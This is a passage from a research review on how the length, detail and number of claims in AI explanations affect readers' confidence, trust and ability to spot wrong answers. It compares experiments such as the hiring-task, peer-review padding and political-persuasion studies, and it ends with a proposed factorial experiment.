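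The experiments therefore show that longer explanations from these models raised readers' confidence without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They are weaker evidence that the number of words caused the increase. A direct test would add words to an explanation without changing its reasons.

Mixing the styles may also have exaggerated the effect. The same participant might read a 115-word explanation, then a nine-word statement, then a 34-word explanation. "I am sure that the answer is [A]" looks thin next to a full paragraph. If each participant had seen only one length, ratings for the different lengths might have been closer, because participants would have had nothing longer or shorter to compare it with.

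### The participants and the age of the models

Most participants could not have answered the multiple-choice questions alone. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier work in which people without specialist knowledge scored 35% on similar questions, where guessing would score 25% on average. We can therefore learn little about experts from these results.

The researchers looked for an effect of expertise. At the end, participants estimated how well they would do on similar questions in each of the ten topics. For GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half right were slightly better than the rest at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (AUC of 0.60 against 0.58), but the Bayes factor was below 1, and calibration error was almost identical. Results for PaLM 2 were similar.

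This was a weak test. The median estimate was between 30% and 45% depending on the topic, so the "higher expertise" group probably contained few real experts, and people are often poor judges of their own knowledge. The comparison also looked only at how well people discriminated overall, so it did not test whether knowledgeable readers are less swayed by length, as Wood and colleagues' results would predict.

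Participants had less reason than the tenant to read closely. In the first version, they earned $8, which Steyvers and colleagues estimated at about $12 an hour. That implies about 40 minutes for 40 questions. Participants therefore spent about a minute reading each question and explanation, rating the answer and choosing one themselves, and a person deciding whether to sign a lease would presumably take longer.

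The models are now old (GPT-3.5 wrote its explanations in 2023), and current models make fewer mistakes on questions like these. Readers' average confidence of 77% is far too high if a model is right 55% of the time, but too low if it is right 90% of the time. The effect of length is a finding about readers, so it may persist as models improve. But it could change if newer models' long explanations contain more useful evidence, or if people have learned from using chatbots that a long answer can be wrong.

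### Replications and later interpretations

Nobody appears to have repeated the nine-style experiment with newer models. Most later work follows up on other parts of it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), for instance, cites the finding that default explanations lead people to overestimate accuracy, and tests explanations on people who can't solve the problems themselves.

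Steyvers and Peters later described the length result slightly differently, writing that users tend to interpret longer responses as more confident. But participants had rated how likely the answer was to be right, not how confident the model seemed. The two judgments can differ, because a reader can think a chatbot sounds very sure of itself but is probably wrong.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) measured perceived correctness and apparent confidence separately and found that one can change with little change in the other. Its 210 participants read exchanges from a puzzle task in which one partner told another where to place a piece, and judged whether the second partner had got it right. Compared with generic replies, replies that described the move in more detail lowered perceived correctness from 77.6 to 67.3 out of 100, while apparent confidence hardly changed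 (85.5 and 85.7). Detail also helped participants tell right moves from wrong ones: they rated both about equally with generic replies, but rated right moves 16.8 points higher with descriptions.

This is close to the opposite of what Steyvers and colleagues found, but the two studies added different kinds of detail. Readers can compare a description of a move with the instruction, whereas most non-physicists have very little to compare with a paragraph on the conservation of momentum. The partner in the puzzle task also placed only 36% of pieces correctly, so the drop in perceived correctness made people's judgments more accurate.

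Other studies suggest that the effect may not grow steadily with length. In *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, Maehigashi and Yamada gave people AI advice on choosing a route. Explanations of 300 and 1,000 Japanese characters both increased acceptance compared with 50, but the effects of 100 and 300 characters did not differ significantly. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), a study of 24 people, participants were most likely to reject wrong answers when the answers were of medium length.

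## Later experiments that varied length or detail, with mixed results

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment with 752 people, who agreed with an AI's answer about as much when it gave one reason as when it gave three, and more than when it gave none. Results from other recent experiments conflict with this finding and with each other. In some, shorter texts earned more trust or made mistakes easier to catch.

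### One reason or three in a hiring task

Participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment played hiring managers and judged 40 job candidates. For the first 20, they saw each candidate's scores for education and experience, along with ten past candidates and the decision on each. They chose whether to hire, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and chose again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct choice. For the last 20, they also saw a score for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have this score. Personality fit carried the most weight in the formula that set the correct answers, so participants now had good reason to overrule the AI sometimes.

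One group saw only the recommendation, after a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". The other two groups also saw brief or extensive reasoning. Gemini's raw reasoning was too long to read in a reasonable time, so the researchers used a model to condense it. The extensive version gave three reasons, one per paragraph, and the brief version gave only the first. The methods section describes the brief version as the extensive one cut short, but the appendix gives a separate prompt that extracts the first line of reasoning from the raw text. In the paper's example, the brief version repeats the first paragraph of the extensive one word for word and then states the decision, so the two procedures give the same result there.

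That example concerns a candidate with the lowest education score and middling experience. The brief version, about 60 words long, notes that the company had turned down someone with the same experience and a better education. The extensive version, about 180 words long, adds that the company had hired people with so little education only when they had exceptional experience, and that this candidate resembles others it had rejected. This comparison is cleaner than the one in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, where long and short explanations could make different arguments, but it still varies the number of reasons as well as the number of words.

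| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, last 20 candidates | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from first 20 to last 20 | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Reasoning raised agreement most clearly on the last 20 candidates, by about 4 percentage points, or a little under one extra decision per person. Brief and extensive reasoning did not differ significantly in either half. Each group had about 250 people, enough to detect a fairly small difference. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that the true gap was at most about 2 points in the first half and 3 in the second.

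The personality score made all three groups more accurate, but the two groups that saw reasoning gained less than the group that didn't. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning made participants stick with the AI when their own information should have overruled it. Agreement with the AI did fall less in those two groups once the score appeared, by about 9 points compared with 11.5 in the group without reasoning. However, the accuracy gain is measured from the first half to the second, so it can be smaller because people started better or because they finished worse. Showing reasoning slightly improved accuracy in the first half, when the AI was more accurate than the participants, which probably explains part of the smaller gain. The pattern resembles an acceptance shift, in which people go along with the AI more often. This would help accuracy when the AI has as much information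 as they do and hurt it when the AI has less. The published agreement rates don't separate right recommendations from wrong ones, so they can't confirm this directly.

Chen and colleagues thought reasoning might help people spot bad recommendations, because models often backtrack or express doubt as they work through a problem. Their prompts asked for reasons that supported the decision and for a clear verdict, which probably removed most of those signs. One remains in the printed example. The first reason relies on the company's rejection of someone with an education score of 4 and an experience score of 3, but the second mentions in passing that the company had hired someone with the same education and less experience. A careful reader of the long version could therefore see that the rejection was an odd case, while a reader of the short version would have to find this in the list of past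 candidates.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) takes Steyvers and colleagues' result to mean that readers treat wordiness as a sign of expertise and so don't check whether they understand. That alone doesn't explain why 180 words were no more persuasive than 60.

### Catching errors in short, medium and long answers

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman and colleagues at the software company SAP tested how well people notice mistakes in answers of different lengths. The 24 participants, who worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and logistics, each judged 15 answers by OpenAI's GPT-5. The questions were adapted from the Watson-Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. One question gives a short statement about free speech and democracy and asks whether the statement depends on a particular assumption. Each answer had a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no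 conclusion. Eight answers were right, and the researchers had planted an error in the other seven. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into thirds by length.

The table gives the estimates from their statistical model. The last column, calculated here from the other two, is *d′*, the measure of discrimination. A *d′* of zero means people can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

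| Length of answer | Accepted right answers | Rejected wrong answers (95% interval) | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 25% (13 to 42%) | −0.1 |
| Medium | 81% | 54% (36 to 71%) | 1.0 |
| Long | 80% | 31% (17 to 49%) | 0.3 |

On these figures, participants accepted short wrong answers about as readily as short right ones, but were much better at telling right from wrong when answers were of medium length. That would be a change in discrimination, which Steyvers and colleagues did not find.

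The evidence for it is weak. The seven wrong answers were spread over three lengths, so there were only two or three at each. Each question had one answer at one length, so the result for medium answers may only mean that two or three questions had errors that were easy to spot. The intervals are also wide. If the estimates are treated as independent, the gap between medium and short is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.02), but the gap between medium and long could be (p is about 0.07). These p-values are probably too low, because the model allowed for differences in difficulty between questions but not for differences in how well participants judged answers.

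The planted errors were also unusual. The researchers changed only the conclusion, so each wrong answer contained a sound analysis followed by the opposite conclusion. One participant remarked that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Readers could catch such an error by checking the last line against the lines before it, which takes attention but no knowledge of the subject. When a chatbot is wrong about a lease, its explanation will usually support the wrong conclusion, so comparing the two won't reveal the error. Participants also had to say whether the response as a whole was correct, and someone who agreed with the analysis but not the conclusion could reasonably have answered either way. Friedman and colleagues recommend a follow-up with answers of 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information.

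A tutoring study provides some further support for shorter answers. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that a less wordy chatbot helped science and technology learners detect errors that involved logical fallacies, but did not lead them to consult other resources more. The study was quasi-experimental, without full random assignment, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. In an earlier study by Li's team, according to Stevens Institute of Technology, learners who encountered chatbot errors got 25 to 30% of their practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for those who encountered none.

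### More facts and more sources

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring how likely people thought an answer was to be right, which neither the hiring task nor the critical-thinking task recorded. Its 304 participants each rated 12 factual claims from certainly false (0) to certainly true (100), and 12 opinions on a similar scale of agreement. They rated each claim or opinion again after reading an AI response about it.

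The responses varied in detail and in tone. Low-detail responses contained one source, one key fact and at most one statistic, while high-detail responses contained at least two of each. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly"). The AI was always right on factual claims, though participants didn't know this. It agreed with the participant on opinions half the time.

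Wu and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the AI's position:

$$\text{belief shift}=a\,(x_p-x_i)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* and *x<sub>p</sub>* are the ratings before and after reading, and *a* is 1 if the AI supported the statement and −1 if it opposed it. Someone who moves from 40 to 65 after the AI supports a statement has a belief shift of 25 and has also crossed the midpoint of the scale, which counts as a change of stance.

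High-detail responses increased belief shift by 3.7 points, with a standard error of 1.2, and multiplied the odds of a change of stance by about 2.4. A person with a 20% chance of changing their stance after a low-detail response would have about a 37% chance after a high-detail one. These estimates strictly describe hedged responses because of how the researchers coded their model, but the researchers found no significant evidence that the effect of detail depended on tone. Tone mattered at least as much as detail. Compared with hedged responses, neutral ones increased belief shift by 5.8 points and emphatic ones by 3.4, but only neutral ones made a change of stance significantly more likely.

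People moved further on facts (15.4 points on average) than on opinions (10.9). The share who sided with the AI rose from 63% to 80% on facts and from 50% to 65% on opinions. The analysis did not test whether the effect of detail differed between the two, so the experiment doesn't show that extra detail is more persuasive for facts. Differences between low and high detail were larger among people whose first rating was close to the midpoint, which suggests that prior conviction matters. Similarly, extra words swayed the least knowledgeable students in Wood and colleagues' experiment.

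A reader who moves further towards the AI's answer after seeing two sources and two statistics may be responding sensibly, since two sources are normally better evidence than one. The AI was also never wrong on the factual claims, so every move towards it on those claims was an improvement. The experiment therefore shows that detail persuades people, but it could not show whether detail makes them accept wrong answers. The researchers also excluded ten people who got fewer than half the facts right. They had mostly ended up on the opposite side from the AI, so excluding them may slightly exaggerate its influence.

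### When shorter explanations earned more trust

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, found more trust after shorter explanations. BDI agents are programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, not language models. A full explanation lists every goal, condition and preference behind an action, while a contrastive explanation covers only why the agent did one thing instead of another. In Winikoff's example, an agent that wants coffee fetches its own staff card to use the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is not in her office. Asked why it took its own card instead of someone else's, the agent gives two reasons, that it has a card and that it prefers to use its own.

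In an experiment with 104 people, median trust in a pancake-making robot was 3.5 out of 5 after contrastive explanations and 3.0 after full ones. For a search-and-rescue drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less inclined to believe that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation.

Winikoff suspects that explanations can be too long or too complex. But the contrastive versions were shorter and also left out irrelevant reasons. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether the level of detail was too little, about right or too much, which makes it less likely that people just found the full explanations too long. Irrelevant reasons may make a system look confused, just as weak reasons to quit smoking seemed to dilute strong ones in Weaver and colleagues' experiment.

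In *Shorter and Simpler* (2025), researchers at Pennsylvania State University had 194 people ask Google's Gemini about four controversial health topics. One group could not customise the answers, one could if they wished, and one had to. Customising gave people a greater sense of control. Those who felt more in control were more satisfied, found Gemini more credible and expressed stronger intentions to check its answers.

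The experiment never varied brevity on its own, although the paper's title suggests that brevity produced these benefits. Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps* says that users can change an answer's length or tone, simplify its language or ask for more detail. Participants in the customising groups could therefore have read answers that were longer than the originals. Lee, Hua and Alayoubi's account of the project, *Unveiling the Nature of Generative AI Customization*, shows that the researchers were interested in control from the start. They had predicted that control would make Gemini more credible and that this credibility would make people less likely to check. Instead, control increased people's intentions to check, and credibility had no effect on them.

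Control is the better-supported explanation, though it isn't firmly established. The researchers randomly assigned the chance to customise, but they measured the sense of control rather than assigning it, and people may report feeling more in control because they like an answer. A fairer test of brevity would show the answers one group had shortened to a second group that couldn't customise them. If the second group found Gemini equally credible, the shorter text would be responsible. Participants also reported only their intentions, and many people who intend to check a chatbot's health advice never do.

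### Why the results differ

The experiments asked different things of their readers, and that accounts for much of the disagreement.

| Experiment | What varied | What readers could go on | Outcome | Effect of more text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Median of 9, 34 or 115 words (GPT-3.5) | Usually little knowledge of the subject | Probability that the answer is right | Higher confidence, no better discrimination |
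| Chen and colleagues | No reason, one or three (0, about 60 or 180 words) | Past cases, and later a score that the AI lacked | Agreement | Higher with one reason, hardly any higher with three |
| Friedman and colleagues | 42 to 150 words | The analysis, which contradicted a wrong conclusion | Judging the answer right or wrong | Best at medium length, on weak evidence |
| Wu and colleagues | One or several facts and sources | Their own first opinion | Change in belief | Larger change |
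| Winikoff | All reasons or only the relevant ones | A description of the situation | Trust, belief that the system acted correctly | Lower trust |

Agreement is a less sensitive measure than confidence, because a small rise in confidence only changes the decisions of people who are close to undecided. If a third reason raises a hiring manager's confidence in a recommendation from 70% to 78%, the manager follows the recommendation either way. In the first half of the hiring task, participants agreed with the AI about nine times in ten, which left few undecided cases. There were more among the last 20 candidates, but the third reason made no visible difference there either.

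Readers probably also rely less on length as a clue when they already have independent evidence. Participants in the hiring task made their own decision before they saw the AI's reasoning, and they could compare that reasoning with the past cases in front of them. Most people who read GPT-3.5's explanations of physics or law had nothing comparable.

The experiments also differed in whether each person saw several lengths, as Steyvers and colleagues' participants did. In the hiring task, each person saw only one kind of reasoning, and length made almost no difference. This fits the idea that readers judge length by comparison, as does the effect of detail on Wu and colleagues' participants, who saw both levels. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this idea, and Wood and colleagues found that length affected uninformed students who each read only one version.

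### Do the first few sentences do most of the work?

On the last 20 candidates in the hiring task, one reason raised agreement by 4.0 points and two further reasons added 0.4. The gap was smaller in the first half, at 1.3 points and 0.7. Steyvers and colleagues found stronger evidence for adding a short explanation than for lengthening it, though stronger evidence does not necessarily mean a larger effect. Maehigashi and Yamada found no clear difference between 100 and 300 characters. These results are all compatible with the idea that having some explanation matters a lot and having more of it matters little.

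An experiment that held length roughly constant supports the same conclusion. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people AI predictions either alone or with explanations that ranged from neutral to extremely persuasive. The explanations made people rely more on the predictions, whether right or wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate.

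Later sentences might add little for at least two reasons. The first reason an explanation gives may be its best one. In Chen and colleagues' printed example, the first reason cites a specific precedent, while the third appeals to a general pattern. Alternatively, readers may stop early. The reasoning in the hiring task appeared at 20 words a second, so an extensive version of 180 words would have finished appearing after about nine seconds, but reading it properly would take most of a minute. Participants could decide as soon as the text was complete, and after a dozen candidates many of them may have read the first paragraph and skipped the rest. In that case, the experiment shows that people ignore a long explanation, and is weaker evidence of how they respond to one they have read.

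Wood and colleagues' result is the main evidence that added length can still persuade people after the first few sentences. Their short versions were already longer than the brief reasoning in the hiring task, and doubling them still swayed students who knew little about the topic. Those students were judging a policy and had no past cases to consult. An experiment could settle the question for factual answers by showing each non-expert either the first sentence, the first three or the first ten of the same explanation. It would record their confidence and reading time. Reversing the order of the reasons for half the participants would show whether the first sentences persuade because they come first or because they are the strongest.

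## Separating length from informational content

Cutting an explanation down to its first few sentences removes reasons as well as words. If readers then became less confident, we couldn't tell whether the missing reasons or the shorter length had caused it. Most experiments on AI answers so far have this problem. Steyvers and colleagues' long and short explanations sometimes made different arguments, and Chen and colleagues' brief version left out two of the three reasons.

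### What else changes with length

A three-paragraph answer about a lease differs from a one-line answer in more than length. It contains more claims, such as ones about agency and joint ownership, and some of those may be good evidence. It shows more steps of the argument, so a reader has more places to spot a mistake. It also takes longer to appear on the screen and to read.

These differences can push confidence in different directions. If the chatbot's answer is wrong and each claim in the explanation has an independent 10% chance of containing a mistake that the tenant would notice, the tenant will notice at least one mistake 19% of the time with two claims and 47% of the time with six. A longer explanation would then make the tenant less confident in wrong answers. But explanations of right answers can also contain claims that look wrong. If 3% of the claims in them do, the chance of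 a false alarm rises from 6% with two claims to 17% with six.

Asking a model for a longer or shorter answer doesn't isolate length, because the model also changes what it says. Marusich and colleagues note that prompts for different persuasive styles produce texts of very different lengths, and that limiting length can make a text less persuasive.

Length and content also go together in what people write. Mori, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *WarrantScore*, looked at peer reviews of research papers. In a set of 50 reviews, the rank correlation between a review's word count and people's ratings of how well it supported its claims was 0.77. In another set of 509, where people rated objectivity, it was 0.33. These correlations don't show whether the raters rewarded length itself or the longer reviews gave more evidence.

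### Padding peer reviews

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested how length alone affects people's ratings of a review. They took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, and padded each by hand, raising the average length from 268 words to 755. They then recruited 458 people who had reviewed other papers at the conference or supervised their reviewing. Each person received one of the ten papers with either the original or the padded review, chosen at random, and rated the review's quality.

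The researchers padded reviews by turning section headings into introductory sentences, repeating the summary in later sections, writing out multiple-choice ratings in words, and copying material from the abstract of the paper under review. In one review, the heading "Training efficiency" became "The second con in my opinion is regarding the training efficiency," but the criticism under it, that the method might be slow on large datasets, stayed the same.

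| Rating | Scale | Average gain from padding | Chance that the padded version rates higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 1 to 7 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Coverage of the required aspects | −2 to 2 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Constructive feedback | −2 to 2 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Support for its judgements | −2 to 2 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Understanding of the paper | −2 to 2 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The last column is calculated like AUC but compares padded and original versions of the same review instead of right and wrong answers, so 0.5 would mean that padding had no effect. The average rating for overall quality rose from 3.73 to 4.29 with padding, on a scale where 3 means "fair" and 4 means "good".

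The padding had some content. Evaluators were instructed on the rating form to consider whether the review commented on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution. The original reviews gave scores for these, and the padding could restate the scores in sentences, which may have made it easier to agree that the review covered them. The padding also used material from the abstract to describe parts of the paper that the original review had left out, which evaluators could mistake for understanding. The gains for constructive feedback and support are harder to explain this way, because the padding added no advice or evidence.

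These evaluators were experts, and they had the paper in front of them. Similarly, the most knowledgeable students in the study by Wood and colleagues thought a wordier speaker was more expert but were hardly more persuaded.

The peer-review result therefore doesn't carry over directly to confidence in an AI answer. People rating quality can reward effort, and a long review suggests that someone spent time on it. The tenant could find three paragraphs more thorough than one line and still think the answer is only 60% likely to be correct. Peer reviews also have no answer key, so Goldberg and colleagues could not test whether padding made people worse at telling good judgements from bad ones.

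The trial also doesn't show whether readers notice length only by comparison. Each evaluator saw just one version of the padded review, but the wider study asked outside evaluators to rate all the reviews of a paper, so they probably had reviews of ordinary length to compare it with.

### Explanations with nothing in them

Other researchers have tested explanations with the informational content removed. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) adapted the photocopier experiment to a nutrition app. They asked 30 people to use the app to plan a day's meals for their mother, who in the scenario wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones and ten saw placebos. One placebo read, "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The real version said the algorithm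 would use the details to work out calorie and nutritional needs and build a plan from them.

| | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" (median, 1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

On most of the other questions about trust, the placebo and real groups had the same median. The real explanations were also longer (28 words against 11 in this example), so the extra length didn't increase trust much either.

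With ten people in each group, these results are weak evidence at best. An exact test comparing the salad choices, none of ten versus four of ten, gives a p-value of about 0.09. The placebo explanation also contained some information where it mattered most. It was that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The reason is worthless, but the promise of a better result is a claim about the salad, and the four people who chose it said they wanted the best result for the mother.

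Shymanski and colleagues ran a larger study in 2025, with 189 people in three equal groups. Participants practised choosing the age at which hypothetical people should start drawing US Social Security, the public pension. After each of ten practice cases, they saw the best age. One group also saw a placebo explanation, and another saw what the researchers call an actionable explanation. For someone who should wait until 70, the placebo group read that filing at 70 would pay the most in the long run. The actionable group read that this person would live a long time and so should file later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then did ten more cases without help.

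The two kinds of explanation were similar in length in the printed examples. The three placebos run to 14, 33 and 53 words, and their actionable counterparts to 16, 19 and 45. In the test, people who had read actionable explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for placebos and 2.87 for no explanation. The gap between actionable explanations and placebos was statistically significant, and since the lengths were similar, it comes mainly from content. But these two groups were about equally satisfied with the AI, with ratings within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale.

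However, satisfaction differs from confidence, and these participants had no reason to doubt the AI because each explanation came with the correct answer. The study also found that people who saw placebos were not significantly more satisfied with the practice session than people who saw no explanation.

Some studies have found that poor explanations make people less willing to trust or follow an AI. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with explanations that made more or less sense to a human. When the explanations made little sense, participants underestimated the classifier's accuracy. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess, with an AI's help, whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when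 it gave plausible explanations that didn't reflect how it had reached its prediction. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Bingjie Liu in which placebos increased trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had.

An empty explanation may work only while readers don't notice that it is empty. The nutrition app's placebo explanations were short, polite and attached to a low-stakes choice, much like the request for a small favour at the photocopier. Someone who wants to know whether a lease is binding has more reason to check an explanation's content.

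### Waiting for the answer

Chatbots usually display text as they generate it, so a longer answer takes longer to finish. At 25 tokens a second, 115 words would take about six seconds to appear and 34 words about two. If people assume a slow answer is carefully considered, some of the apparent effect of length could be due to time.

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, varied how long 240 participants waited for replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants used the model for three writing or advice tasks, such as inventing a slogan or helping a colleague who couldn't concentrate at home. The first word of each reply appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the participant's group, and the rest arrived at the same speed for everyone. GPT-4o wrote each reply live, so participants didn't all read identical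 text, but the delay didn't affect what the model wrote.

| Rating (1 to 7) | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughtful | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| Useful | 6.19 | 6.44 | no clear difference from the others |
| Trustworthy | no significant differences between groups | | |

Waiting made the replies seem more thoughtful. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. The evidence that waiting made the replies seem more useful is weaker. Tan and colleagues tested seven ratings, which raised the chance of a false positive. The result for thoughtfulness (p = 0.007) remains narrowly significant after a standard correction for this, but the result for usefulness (p = 0.028) does not.

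Trust stayed about the same, and participants didn't rate how likely a reply was to be right. Most of the tasks had no right answer. Tan and colleagues do cite earlier work in which people judged slower algorithmic advice to be more accurate, so an effect on confidence is plausible. They also delayed only the start of the reply, whereas a long answer mainly delays the end. People can read during that extra time and may not experience it as waiting.

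Experiments that show the whole text at once avoid this problem. Those that imitate a chatbot need to control the timing, which could otherwise give long explanations a second advantage.

### When facts do the persuading

Research on political persuasion suggests that a chatbot's persuasiveness depends most on how many facts it presents. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 AI models. The AI argued for a position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers randomly gave the AI one of eight sets of instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or present plenty of facts and evidence.

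The instruction to use facts moved opinions most, by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, although its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten with the other instructions. The share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%, but the inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made it persuasive. When the researchers told another model, Llama 3.1, to make facts up, its accuracy fell a little further and it became no more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive either.

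If the same holds for factual answers, content itself could persuade readers without helping them judge which answers are right. A chatbot that gives six reasons instead of two would make people more confident in both its right and wrong answers, because they would respond to false reasons as readily as to true ones. An experiment that measured only confidence might mistake this acceptance shift for an effect of word count.

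Hackenburg and colleagues use "information density" to mean the number of claims per conversation, not per word. A conversation with 25 claims is usually longer than one with ten, so their main result doesn't separate the effect of claims from the effect of length. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that, in an analysis including both, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. This supports the idea that the claims themselves persuade people, but the researchers did not vary the number of claims and the number of words independently, so something else about the conversations with more claims could explain the result.

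Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) came closer to an experimental test in *Just the Facts*. They recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4 argue against it. Participants rated their confidence that the theory was true, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. In one condition, the AI had to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive, which roughly halved their length. In another, it had to persuade people without evidence or reasoning. The shorter replies were about as effective as the standard ones at reducing belief, but the replies without evidence or reasoning were substantially less effective.

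This is good evidence that persuasion doesn't require long replies. However, a model that must be brief but persuasive will probably keep its best facts and drop the weaker ones, so the two versions may have differed in the quality of their claims as well as in length. The researchers also chose group sizes that gave them a good chance of detecting a halving of the effect, but they could easily have missed a 10% reduction.

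The AI in these conversations was also trying to change people's minds, unlike most chatbots answering a question about a lease. But current models may put more claims into an ordinary answer than older ones did. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gave a newer model the same persuasion instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues had used, on 60 of the same issues, and counted 2.01 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier study. The two studies differed in other ways, so the newer model may not fully explain the increase. Still, 100 words from GPT-3.5 may not contain the same amount of information as 100 words from a 2026 model, so results about length from one may not apply to the other.

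### A design that would separate the factors

An experiment could vary the number of words and the number of claims independently. For each question, a model would answer and write six claims supporting its answer. The researchers would pick two of the six at random, so that the shorter set was not just the best two. They would write four explanations, one for each combination of two or six claims and 90 or 180 words. The longer versions would introduce and repeat the same claims without adding new reasons, much as Goldberg and colleagues padded the reviews.

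Half of the model's answers would be right and half wrong. The wrong answers should be the model's own mistakes, shown with its original explanations, because errors that researchers plant may be unusually easy to spot. Participants would be unable to answer the questions themselves. Each explanation would appear all at once and stay on the screen for 60 seconds before participants could estimate the probability that the answer was right. At 240 words a minute, that is enough time to read 180 words.

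The table gives made-up averages to show what each explanation of the length effect predicts. In each cell, the first number is confidence in right answers and the second is confidence in wrong ones.

| If this is true | 2 claims, 90 words | 2 claims, 180 words | 6 claims, 90 words | 6 claims, 180 words | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More words raise confidence | 70 / 62 | 78 / 70 | 70 / 62 | 78 / 70 | The same in all four |
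| More claims raise confidence, true or false | 70 / 62 | 70 / 62 | 78 / 70 | 78 / 70 | The same in all four |
| Readers weigh the claims and notice some errors | 70 / 62 | 70 / 62 | 76 / 54 | 76 / 54 | Higher with six claims |
| Readers can weigh six claims only if the text isn't crammed | 70 / 62 | 70 / 62 | 70 / 62 | 76 / 54 | Higher only with six claims in 180 words |
| Only waiting time matters | 70 / 62 | 70 / 62 | 70 / 62 | 70 / 62 | The same in all four |

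Most experiments on length compare conditions like those in the first and last cells. The first two rows have the same predictions in those cells, so these experiments can't separate the effect of words from the effect of claims. An experiment in which the AI is always right, as it was on the factual claims in Wu and colleagues' study, can't show whether people believe every claim or weigh the claims properly. With six claims, confidence in right answers would rise to 78 if people believed every claim and to 76 if they weighed them properly, and only wrong answers would reveal the difference.

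More than one row could be partly true. If *C* is average confidence, and its subscripts give the number of claims and then the number of words, the separate effects are

$$\text{words}=\tfrac12\left[(C_{2,180}-C_{2,90})+(C_{6,180}-C_{6,90})\right]$$

$$\text{claims}=\tfrac12\left[(C_{6,90}-C_{2,90})+(C_{6,180}-C_{2,180})\right]$$

The same arithmetic works for AUC. In the first row of the table, words add 8 points of confidence and claims add none. In the second row, claims add 8 points and words add none.

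Testing the effect of time would require one more group. These participants would read the 90-word explanations, but the text would take as long to appear as 180 words from a chatbot. If they were more confident than people who saw the same text all at once, delay would explain at least part of the length effect in ordinary use.

Each participant should see only one of the four kinds of explanation, since people who see several may judge length by contrast. This makes average confidence harder to compare between groups, because some people habitually give higher ratings than others, but such habits don't affect each person's AUC. If every participant judged 20 right and 20 wrong answers, about 300 people in the four main groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.03 difference in AUC between explanations with two claims and those with six. The experiment would need more participants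 than this, because the calculation assumes that people differ only by chance, and some people are better judges than others.

Writing the padding would be the hardest part. Two claims spread over 180 words may sound evasive, and six claims in 90 words may be hard to follow. A pretest like Wood and colleagues' could check for both problems. The padding would also have to exclude words such as "clearly" and "perhaps", because stated certainty affects confidence too.

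## Experiments comparing answers with and without explanations

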